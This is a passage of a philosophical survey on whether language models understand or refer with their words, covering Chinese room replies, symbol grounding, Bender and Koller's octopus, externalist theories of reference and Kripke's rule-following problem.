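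According to the virtual mind reply, the understanding may belong to a mind that the running program creates, distinct from both the man and the whole system. Similarly, a games console can run two characters with different abilities, neither of which is the console. David Cole supported this reply by imagining that the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, but would reflect beliefs, memories and tastes that come from the program and its database. Searle's personality would affect them only through his industriousness.

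Cole then imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with a different set of memories and opinions expressed in each language. When asked in either language whether it speaks the other, the program outputs that it doesn't. If there are minds here at all, there seem to be two, since one mind can't both know Korean and be wholly ignorant of it. In that case, neither mind can be identical with the man or with the single system that produces both.

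Cole's argument shows that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, Searle need not be the one who has it. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't prove that there is no understanding, though Cole's argument doesn't prove that there is any. A novelist can write letters from two characters who share no memories, and nobody concludes that two extra minds exist. But the novelist works out what each character would say, and the man in the room does not. If the answers fit together over a long conversation in which the characters learn new facts and change their opinions, running the program makes them fit.

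Much of the resistance to both replies comes from the feeling that paper and rules couldn't understand anything. Searle said he was embarrassed even to answer the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese and some "bits of paper" might together understand it. Roger Penrose, who accepts the Chinese room argument, imagined a room the size of India in which people did the processing, and found it implausible that some disembodied understanding would accompany their work. Cole tried to produce the opposite feeling by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. He suggested that the neurons would find it just as implausible that together they were producing someone who understood English.

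Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He sees none because he is waving the magnet far too slowly. Steven Pinker thought the room misleads us in the same way, by slowing the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Tim Maudlin disagreed that speed matters, noting that we would still understand our own languages even if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster. Even if Maudlin is right, the magnet example shows that someone can look at the right kind of process in an unfamiliar form and wrongly conclude that it can't produce the effect. We could be making the same mistake about the room, so the feeling that nothing there understands is poor support for a premise that is supposed to hold for every program.

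### A running program and a program on a shelf

The first premise of the wide argument, that programs are purely formal, is true of a program printed in a book. Daniel Dennett noted that a program on a shelf can't cause anything, even simple addition. It has to run, and a running program is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages. Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because the argument moves from a recipe on paper to what happens when someone follows it.

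Searle has a reasonable answer to this. A recipe specifies flour and butter, which make a cake crumbly, but a program does not specify what the computer must be made of. He had argued in 1980 that any special causal powers of a particular machine are irrelevant, because the same program could run in a system of water pipes. The program itself guarantees only the power "to produce the next stage of the formalism when the machine is running".

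Searle thought a running machine's power to get from one state to the next was almost nothing. For a short-armed theorist it is most of what matters, since short-armed roles consist largely of such steps. The parody shows that conclusions about running machines do not follow from premises about bare formal systems. Whether this power is enough for meaning is still open, and the wide argument gives no separate reason to think it isn't enough.

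Jerry Fodor went further in 1991 and denied that the man in the room runs the program, arguing that each symbol must directly cause the next, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. He was probably right to resist it. Defenders of functional role semantics in particular should not care whether a transistor or a man links two states, as long as the link works reliably.

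In 1990 Searle raised a different difficulty. He no longer accepted that syntax is a physical property of a computer, as mass is. He argued that a machine computes only because someone treats some of its physical states as 0s and others as 1s, and that people could treat almost anything this way. For example, he said the wall behind him must contain some pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as Wordstar, an early word-processing program. If having the same structure is enough to run a program, then the wall is running Wordstar, and a big enough wall is running every program.

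Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that walls do not implement Wordstar, because a computer must be such that it would also do the right thing in circumstances that never arise. When someone types 3 + 4 into a calculator, it shows 7, and if she had typed 3 + 5, it would have shown 8. We could record the movements of the molecules in a wall and afterwards choose labels that make them match the calculator's steps for 3 + 4. But nothing about the wall ensures that the molecules would have moved in the way we had labelled "8" if someone had wanted the sum of 3 and 5. Haugeland added that a system must be able to write its symbols and read them back reliably, and no wall does that with a chance pattern of molecules.

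Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain. Nature might contain objects shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one, and he held that the same is true of symbols and programs. Preston explains that if computation depends on an observer and the content of a thought does not, then computation can never be sufficient for content.

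But functional role semantics does not depend on describing what happens in a machine as computation. Searle allowed that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a running text editor. He denied only that the pattern would amount to computing without an observer. Whether an engineer calls the calculator's higher voltage "1" or "0", the same keys still produce the same display, and different keys would have produced a different one. According to the theory, these causal relations fix meaning, and they hold whichever label she chooses.

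Searle's later argument also creates a problem for his earlier one. He said that in 1980 he had simply assumed that describing a computer in terms of syntax was unproblematic. If he was right to give up this assumption, then a machine is a causal system that people find it useful to describe as manipulating symbols, and that description doesn't imply that the machine has nothing except syntax.

### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

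Most of these replies claim that a running program has more than syntax. William Rapaport's reply is bolder, since he thinks syntax of the right kind is enough. He had already expressed sympathy for Cole's arguments in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport 1990).

We usually think of semantics as relating words to things of a different sort. Rapaport's "syntactic semantics" relates them to concepts inside the system, which the system represents with further symbols. The Chinese word for "hamburger" would be linked to the system's concept of a hamburger, which would be linked to its concepts of food and burning. Relations among symbols are syntactic, so if understanding a word consists in linking it with concepts in this way, understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure.

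In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of such a network, a computer state could represent kiwis because it is connected to "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. "Flightless" could get its content from a negation sign attached to a representation of being able to fly. Enough of these connections would form something like a dictionary inside the machine.

Rapaport's account explains rather well what the man in the room lacks. He has a concept of a hamburger, but nothing connects it to the Chinese symbol. If someone told him the translation, he would connect the two and understand the word. On this view, he would have gained only a link between one inner symbol and another. The program may contain such a link even though the man does not, so the system could understand a word that he doesn't.

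The obvious objection is that the whisper helps only because the man's own concept is already about hamburgers. Linking "squiggle" to "squoggle" would not help anyone who didn't know what "squoggle" meant, and a million more links seem only to postpone the problem. Schank's program may have got the links right without knowing what any of the items were. By 2015 Schank himself was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

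Ray Kurzweil's defence of machine understanding suggests the reply that if meaningless parts ruled out understanding, human beings wouldn't understand anything either. A brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which have no meaning in themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the smallest parts of a system must have meaning. It is less helpful for a word like "hamburger", because the brain's chemistry is connected to actual hamburgers through the nose and eyes. Rapaport's view works best for words like "and", whose meaning may well consist of links among symbols. It also plausibly explains part of what it takes to grasp the content of "hamburger", but it does not explain how a system could know what the word refers to if its concepts were connected only to each other.

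### Whether understanding requires consciousness

By 2010 Searle was saying that the room demonstrates that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The original argument had not been about consciousness. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had come to identify intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality, and wrote that the mind consists of subjective experiences "right down to the ground". He seems to have allowed that a thought may be unconscious at a given moment if it could become conscious. Terry Horgan agreed in 2013 that the real moral of the room is that genuine original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character of their own.

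If that is right, Searle's confidence about the man who had memorised the rules is easier to understand, because the man can tell by introspection that he is not following the Chinese story. Even this would not quite settle the matter. Experiments on people with surgically separated brain hemispheres suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness, so there might be an experience of understanding Chinese in the man's head that was not his.

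A defender of functional role semantics can agree that conscious comprehension requires consciousness but deny that grasping content does. Dennett thought Searle had conflated two claims: that we can't get meaning from syntax, and that we can't get consciousness of meaning from syntax. The second claim may well be true, but the third premise of the wide argument is the first claim.

There is also some reason to think that experience does not determine content. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a person who hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything else in her is as it would be in somebody adding 5 and 7. It seems natural to say that she understood the question about 5 and 7 and had a strange experience while doing so. If she were puzzled by her own answer, or insisted that the question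 had been about 10 and 14, we might say something else, but then her states would also have different functional roles.

Another common but less convincing reply is that if there could be people who behaved exactly as we do and had no experiences, then on Searle's view we could not tell which of our neighbours understood English. Searle answered a similar objection in 1980 by saying that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. The reply is about how we know who understands, and a requirement for understanding might be real even if we had no test for it.

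Searle's positive account of understanding is easier to criticize. He thought he understood English because he was an organism with a certain biological structure, and that any machine that understood would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons replaced the cells in a speaker's brain, one by one, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn said, the speaker would in all likelihood go on talking exactly as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. She would still order hamburgers, send back the burned ones and explain why. Searle could accept this, since meaning could disappear without any single replacement making the difference, just as a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. But he would have to say what the cells had contributed to the meaning of "hamburger" that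 the chips did not, and the phrase "the causal powers of the brain" names that contribution without explaining it.

In a debate with Emanuele Severino published in 2022, Penrose defended the idea that understanding requires awareness as a point about what the word "understanding" normally means. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), argue that language models genuinely understand language without experiencing anything. They distinguish the structure of meanings from conscious access to that structure. Their example is the mathematical concept of a group. Once Évariste Galois had introduced it, groups had many properties that no mathematician had yet thought of. They conclude that meaning extends further than anyone's consciousness of it. The example makes it plausible that there are conceptual relations nobody has experienced, but a textbook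 that defines groups does not grasp those relations, so something more must be true of a language model if it understands them. They think that language models are sensitive to relations among meanings. They agree with Searle that his original room was not, which they attribute to its primitive rulebook, but Searle had offered to follow any rulebook his critics liked.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, defends Searle's verdict on machines without relying on consciousness. He describes a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is conscious and copies them on purpose, but she means nothing by them. Krzanowski infers that even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its words. Searle and Horgan can accept this, since they claimed only that consciousness is necessary for understanding.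 Functional role semantics can accept it as well, because the copyist draws no conclusions from the hieroglyphs and does nothing because of what they mean, so they have hardly any role in her thinking. Krzanowski believes that she and the models lack commitment to the truth of what they write. If they had it, a false sentence would be a mistake by their own standards and not only by a reader's.

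## Whether roles without contact with the world give words reference

Two speakers can reason with a word in exactly the same way and still refer to different things. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 with the story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks, tastes and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. Suppose nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. A speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth both ask for "water" when they are thirsty, and both infer from "this is water" that it will put out a fire. The word has the same short-armed role for both of them, because a short-armed role includes only what happens inside the speaker. But the first speaker's word refers to H₂O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ, so short-armed roles do not determine reference.

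Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that chemists discovered what water was and did not give the word a new meaning. This answers the objection that "water" covered both liquids until chemists narrowed its meaning. The reply seems right about "water", which we use for a kind of stuff whose nature we may not know, but it is less convincing about "hamburger". If a restaurant on Twin Earth served minced beef in a bun, most of us would call it a hamburger, even if the beef contained XYZ. The problem does not arise at all for some words, such as "bishop" in chess, an example from Lyre (2024) in *Understanding AI*. A bishop is simply the piece that moves and captures along diagonals, so a program can have the right role for "bishop" without any contact with carved pieces of wood. Twin Earth is mainly a problem for names and for words like "water" and "elm".

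Block and Harman can both accept Putnam's verdict. On Block's two-factor theory, the two speakers' words have the same role but differ in reference. On Harman's theory, the roles also differ, because they extend to the liquid each speaker sees and drinks.

Suppose engineers on each planet train a program only on text, and the text is the same on both planets. The two programs could then be identical. On Block's theory, they have the same role for "water", or as much of one as text allows. Whether the Earth program's word also refers to H₂O depends on which theory of reference is correct. A theory that requires perception would rule it out, while one that accepts links through other people might allow it. On Harman's view, the program's own role includes the text and, further back, the people who wrote it and the water they drank. But Harman explained roles through perception and action, and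 this program neither perceives water nor does anything with it, so it is doubtful that such an indirect connection is enough.

A camera would give the program inputs that water itself causes. For Block, these inputs would fill out the short-armed role and might also supply the missing reference. Software tools would let the program affect the world, since a program that can place supermarket orders can have bottled water delivered. A robot that finds a tap and fills a glass meets most of Harman's conditions, and its connection to water would satisfy all but a few theories of reference.

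### The robot reply and symbol grounding

Some of Searle's critics at Yale proposed a robot of this kind, with a computer inside it, a television camera, and arms and legs, so that it would do something very much like perceiving, walking, hammering nails and eating. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding. Searle pointed out that these critics concede that symbol manipulation is not enough, since they add causal relations with the outside world. A long-armed theorist can readily accept that point.

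Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this and keeps matching symbols by their shapes. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

Fodor answered in 1980 that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, though he admitted that nobody knew which connections were right. In his view, Searle had shown at most that a connection through a little man in the robot's head was the wrong one, which doesn't imply that every connection is wrong. A defender of the robot could even accept a connection through the man because, as with the systems reply, his ignorance shows little about the larger system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy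 describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it names an old friend. If we telephoned Searle and asked him the same question in English, he might say that he sees the four walls of his room. The robot's answer depends on what is in front of its camera. Searle does not know where his symbols come from, but people refer to what they see without knowing anything about their optic nerves.

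The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that a system's symbols need a connection of this kind, and he called the difficulty of supplying one the symbol grounding problem. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) explains the problem with the example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone. She cannot, because looking up each word only leads her to more Chinese words. Rapaport's network of linked symbols seems to have the same problem.

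Harnad's solution was to ground symbols in a robot's capacities to sense and act. Only some words need to be grounded directly. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a short description, so a dictionary becomes useful once the reader has enough grounded words. Harnad later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. That may be true, but a lack of conscious comprehension gives us no reason to doubt that the robot's words refer.

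### The octopus

Bender and Koller applied the grounding problem to language models, which they defined strictly as systems trained only to predict strings. They treat meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. It consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. With "Open the window!", for example, a speaker may intend to get her listener to open a particular window. To understand the expression is to recover the intent. Their argument is roughly this:

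1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to recover the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

They support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

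The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how building one went for B. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

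The last scene no longer holds as a prediction about performance. When Bender and Koller asked the model GPT-2 for help with a bear and some sticks in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about such things. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas developers train models on vast amounts of writing about sticks, ropes and bears. (Developers also train chatbots on human judgments, so they are not language models in the strict sense above.) But good advice cannot refute the story's other claim, which is that if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it could not tell which was the coconut, like the cookbook reader looking for galangal.

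### Postage stamps and perpetual motion machines

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the first premise. They argue that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning, and that this is false of many words. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent. We understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine could exist. San Francisco has no king, but we can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

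Piantadosi and Hill's most interesting example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. People learn the term without considering all these cases, so they cannot be learning a list of referents. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people call something a stamp, very roughly, if one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The word's meaning depends on its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

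If meaning comes from connections like these, whether a model has meaning depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and we can't settle that just by noting that it trained on text. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that training on text could produce the right relations, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. The text is therefore evidence about those concepts, much as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. They add that researchers can sometimes mathematically reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity, so a learner may be able to recover more from text than we would guess. They conclude that language models probably have some of the conceptual roles that give human words their meaning. The octopus has some of them too, though it doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

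This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that meaning is nothing but reference. It is less effective against Bender and Koller's first premise, that meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents. Those intents may be about a bank account or a hypothetical world, so a word could have meaning in this sense without naming a physical object.

The examples also rely on words that do refer, so they do not show that language in general could do without reference. "King of San Francisco" picks out nobody, but "San Francisco" picks out a city, and without that reference we could not have worked out where the king would live. Similarly, there is no "aphid-sized accordion", but there are aphids and accordions. The stamp example shows that a role can determine what would count as a stamp, but only for someone who can already recognise letters and payments. The octopus cannot recognise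 either, so for it the word "stamp" is connected only to other words, as in the Chinese dictionary.

Like hamburgers and chess bishops, stamps are defined largely by what people do with them. Putnam's argument, however, concerns words like "water". Piantadosi and Hill write that when people discovered the composition of water, they enriched their concept and "even revised their reference for the term". If that were right, speakers on Earth and Twin Earth might have referred to the same thing before chemistry, and Twin Earth would be no objection to short-armed theories. But Piantadosi and Hill do not defend the claim, and it conflicts with the natural view that chemists found out what people had been drinking all along.

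They take the moderate position that reference is one optional aspect of a word's full role and, like colour, matters for some concepts but not others. That seems correct. On this view, a text-only model has a fairly good claim to understand "and", "bishop" and perhaps "justice", and a partial claim to understand "stamp". For "water" and "Peano", the name of an Italian mathematician, a role made up of connections to other words leaves out something that matters.

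### Reference inherited from human text

Perhaps text itself can supply the missing contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a very short article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts the claim to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel. But if ants at a picnic happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

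Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. His beliefs cannot explain the difference, since they fit the wrong man. Their explanation relies on an externalist theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam made popular. On Kripke's picture, somebody first gives a thing a name, and later speakers pick the name up from one another. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches.

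In the next case, a language model trains on the article that Luke read and produces the same sentence. Its input has a history that leads back to Peano, though neither the model nor Luke has access to that history. So if the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that it belongs. Membership might require drawing some of the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but they see no difficulty there, because models are best at connections between words. If they are right, a word's functional role could help to qualify a speaker as a user of it, while the word's history determines what it refers to.

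Intentions are a bigger difficulty. Luke refers to Peano partly because he intends to use the name as other people do. Children can have this intention without thinking about reference or communities, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have even that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that speakers still need intentions if externalism is true. Someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature, so we can accept everything Putnam said about water and still hold that a speaker must intend something by the word. This criticism is fair, because a theory of what a word refers to need not explain who counts as using it.

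In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also apply externalism to AI, starting from Kripke's theory. They think many mechanisms fix meaning, perhaps more than we know of. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever consider the standard externalist theories too biased towards human beings to apply to AI unchanged.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask for less than membership of a community. They consider a very simple program that draws single words at random from its training text. If it prints "Shakespeare", they say, the word refers to Shakespeare, because the program has in effect copied it from somebody who was writing about him. The words might happen to fall into the order of a sentence, but the sentence would mean nothing, any more than if the wind had blown sand dunes into its shape. A more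 capable model can produce whole sentences that inherit meaning from its training text. (Names that a model makes up itself are harder to explain in this way.)

The random program shows how little it takes to inherit reference. It understands nothing, but its "Shakespeare" still refers in the way that "hamburger" on a menu does, with derived intentionality. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. They also note that Bender and Koller had mainly asked a different question, whether a model could learn what words relate to. So the cook can agree that the model's word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and still deny that the model knows what it refers to.

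In 2024 Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen. According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), they reject externalism as a general explanation of reference but apparently accept it for certain parts of speech. They credit language models only with meaning that consists in relations among words. An internalist could also use Luke's case against the externalists. The history of the name may settle which man Luke is writing about, but Luke has to supply the thought that "Peano" names a person who proved something, and without that thought he would be closer to the ants.

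### Five positions and where they part

Søgaard sorts the debate by two kinds of meaning. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world. He finds sixteen logically possible combinations of views, and philosophers and researchers have defended five of them.

| Position | What it grants a model trained on text | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
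|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Inferential semantics without reference | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Inferential semantics, with reference through a structure that resembles the world's | Lyre |
| 4 | Inferential semantics, with reference through chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
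| 5 | Inferential semantics, with reference only after further training on human feedback | Patrick Butlin; Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière |

He suspects that the disagreement between positions 1 and 2 is largely about the word "syntax". Both sides can accept that a model infers "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car", but they differ over whether to call that semantic. A functional role theorist should say that the disagreement is about more than words. If inferential relations are part of what gives words content, as position 2 implies, then Searle was wrong to say that no program could be enough for any meaning.

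The step to position 3 depends on a discovery about word vectors. The distances between the vectors for English words form a pattern similar to the one in another language, so researchers can line the two up and extract a bilingual dictionary without giving the system any translations. They can match word vectors with representations of images in much the same way. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words. He calls the result weak referential semantics because it connects words with other representations of the world, not directly with the world.

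He is right to call it weak. If a researcher can match a model's vectors to a set of pictures, the vectors carry much information about the things in the pictures. But the researcher does the matching, and the octopus could have an excellent pattern without ever having encountered anything to match it to. The pattern would also be the same on Twin Earth, so it could not make "water" refer to H₂O rather than XYZ.

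Position 4 can account for that difference, but Søgaard finds it too permissive. Suppose two models read "Benny slams the door", and both learn to complete "Benny slams the" correctly, but one associates doors with slamming and the other associates them with Benny. Their causal links to the text are the same, so the externalist has no reason to say that the first understands better. This is a good objection to externalism as a theory of understanding, but it doesn't seem to harm externalism as a theory of reference, since someone with silly ideas about doors can still talk about doors.

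Søgaard argues against position 5 by imagining a model that developers train further on conversations, which it already handles so well that none of its weights change. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, yet position 5 implies that only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard thinks this is absurd. But the two speakers in Twin Earth are also the same inside and refer to different things, so an externalist who accepts that case can accept this one. It is much harder to believe that only one of two identical programs understands language.

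Søgaard prefers a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics and that the internal pattern and the chain of communication each contribute to reference. He suggests that colour words get their reference more naturally from the pattern, and proper names from the chain. This fits the earlier examples because it lets different words depend on the world in different ways.

### Information and function

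Informational theories hold that an inner state is about whatever it reliably carries information about. The state that a text-only model enters when it processes "hamburger" correlates almost perfectly with that word in its input, but much less well with actual hamburgers, since people often write about hamburgers when there are none nearby. Unless the theory gives a reason to discount the correlation with the word, the state seems to be about the word. A camera would help, because hamburgers themselves could then cause the state.

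On teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which may come from evolution, learning or design. It is unclear what functions a language model's states have. If the model's function is only to predict the next token, its states may only have to keep track of words. But as Søgaard notes, people also select models for what they can do. If developers keep a model because it gives true answers about food, one of its states could have the function of keeping track of hamburgers. Training on human feedback strengthens this case, to the extent that raters prefer true answers to merely likely ones.

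According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, an inner pattern can have content if its correspondence to the world directly explains the system's success. Søgaard thinks language models meet this condition, because several studies found that models perform better when their structure more closely resembles a database of knowledge. Frances Egan objected that whether an explanation counts as direct depends partly on what the people giving it find simple, and a state's content shouldn't depend on that.

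Titus (2024) sets a related condition in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*. A system that understands must behave as it does because of what its states mean. She thinks that language models do not meet this condition. People put words in places that fit their meanings, so a model can produce sensible text by tracking only where words occur. If she is right, a chain leading back to Peano would not help the model understand, because Peano plays no part in explaining what the model does. But we cannot infer that she is right just because the model was trained to predict words, since, as Beckmann and Queloz stressed, a network can do that in very different ways.

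### Systems that see and act

Many systems in 2026 take images as well as text as input, and act through software by searching the web, editing files and running programs. Lyre noted in early 2024 that GPT-4 could process images and that Google had built PaLM-E, a model that combined vision and language to control a robot.

The octopus argument, as it stands, does not apply to such systems. Its second premise is false of them, because their training data contain more than expressions. A system that can sort photographs of coconuts from photographs of mangoes can do what the octopus could not. Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on a huge collection of Java programs, without a compiler or any record of what the programs did. On their account, the meaning of a Java program is a function from its inputs to its outputs, so this model had never encountered the meaning of anything it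 read. A system that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after seeing the output is not in that position. Such a system has even closer contact with files. A file causes it to produce the file's name, and when it issues the command to delete the file, the file is gone. Words like "file" and "folder" therefore have a long-armed role in the full sense for such a system.

With physical things the contact is less direct. Lyre describes a man called Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. He then gets images and video, later the ability to perceive the world directly, and finally a body he can move. Lyre compares Papageno at the stage of images and video to a brain in a vat, because all his images might be fakes. This comparison seems too pessimistic about reference. In Putnam's story of the brain in a vat, a computer generates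 everything the brain experiences, so the brain's word "vat" does not refer to real vats. If Papageno's photographs are of real coconuts, then coconuts helped to cause what he sees, whether or not he can prove it.

Other objections remain. Searle would treat the numbers from a camera as more squiggles, and Titus holds that her argument also covers systems that link images with text. The cook can still object that the model has never tasted a hamburger. But a person born without taste or smell can recognise a hamburger, order one and send it back if it is burned, and nobody would say she does not know what "hamburger" refers to.

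## Error, rules and commitments in a program's use of words

A speaker who knows what "hamburger" refers to can still use the word wrongly. Suppose a robot in a restaurant kitchen names whatever is in front of its camera. It outputs "hamburger" for hamburgers and, when the light is poor, for fish sandwiches too. We would call the fish sandwich outputs mistakes. But if a word's meaning is the role it actually plays, that role includes fish sandwiches in poor light, because they regularly cause the robot to output the word. The robot's word would then mean "hamburger, or fish sandwich in poor light", and the robot would never be wrong.

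The causal version of functional role semantics defines a word's role by what a system does or would do with it, and that includes the system's mistakes. The theory therefore has to explain why a roulette player who thinks black is more "likely" after five reds is making a mistake, rather than using "likely" correctly with a different meaning. If it treats every mistake as a correct use of some other meaning, it can no longer distinguish using a word from misusing it.

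### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a girl has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which works like this:

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

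So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 68 quus 57 is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should have said 5, and 125 was a mistake. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the girl makes it true that she meant plus. She may say that she learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting, but she has only counted finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant something that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it.

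An engineer with a log of a language model's sums is in the same position. If she asks the model for 68 plus 57 and it answers 125, she can rule out quus. But the log still fits some other function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any in the log, and testing another sum would at most raise that limit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses this argument against the idea that past use could determine what a model means by a word in cases far from its training data. The argument applies equally to the girl, since her record is finite too. As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) notes, if there is no fact about whether someone meant plus, there are presumably no facts about meaning at all.

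### What the system would have answered

The obvious reply is that meaning depends on dispositions, not on the record. Before anyone asked, it was already true that the girl would answer 125. The reply looks even better for a model. Its weights stay the same, so if it always picks the most probable token, there is a definite answer it would give to any sum that fits in its input. The engineer can also copy the model and try as many sums as she likes.

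One of Kripke's two main objections is that dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that the girl would die before she finished reading them, and some are too long for the model's input. We could say that she would give the right answer if she had a longer life and a bigger brain, but nobody knows what she would say with a brain like that. An engineer could build a model that accepts longer inputs, but if she has to retrain it, she learns what a different network would do.

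His other, more serious objection is that the dispositional reply counts systematic mistakes as correct answers. Suppose the model consistently fails to carry when the numbers have more than thirty digits. (Without carrying, 68 plus 57 comes to 115.) According to the dispositional reply, the model means a function that matches addition up to thirty digits and leaves out the carrying after that, and it calculates this function perfectly. We can't fix this by counting only the answers the model would give if nothing went wrong, because "wrong" here means failing to add, so we would have to know already that the model meant plus.

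The causal theorist can give a partial answer using Block's idea that some inferences are basic. Suppose the model always gets 8 plus 7 right, carries correctly when it works column by column, and changes its answer to a long sum when asked to check it. Its first answer then conflicts with the steps that should have produced it, so we can count that answer as the mistake without assuming that the model meant plus. This does not help when nothing in the system conflicts with the error. If the robot would still say "hamburger" after examining a fish sandwich as closely as it could, the theorist has to conclude that its word covers both, whereas a person who made the same error would have other people to correct her.

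Kripke's sceptic asks what makes a speaker's "plus" mean addition, and the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on other people. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes this reading as explaining rule-following by public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction, rather than by a private mental fact. Donald Davidson's idea of triangulation also ties the possibility of error to a second person. If a girl adding 68 and 57 had said 5, her teacher would have corrected her. This allows individuals to be wrong, but the community has made only finitely many corrections, and if everyone forgot the same carry, nobody would notice the mistake. *Machines of Meaning* takes the opposite approach and makes norms depend on meaning, so that if "plus" means addition, the girl ought to say 125. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes "plus" mean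 addition, which was the sceptic's question.

### Commitments and scorekeeping

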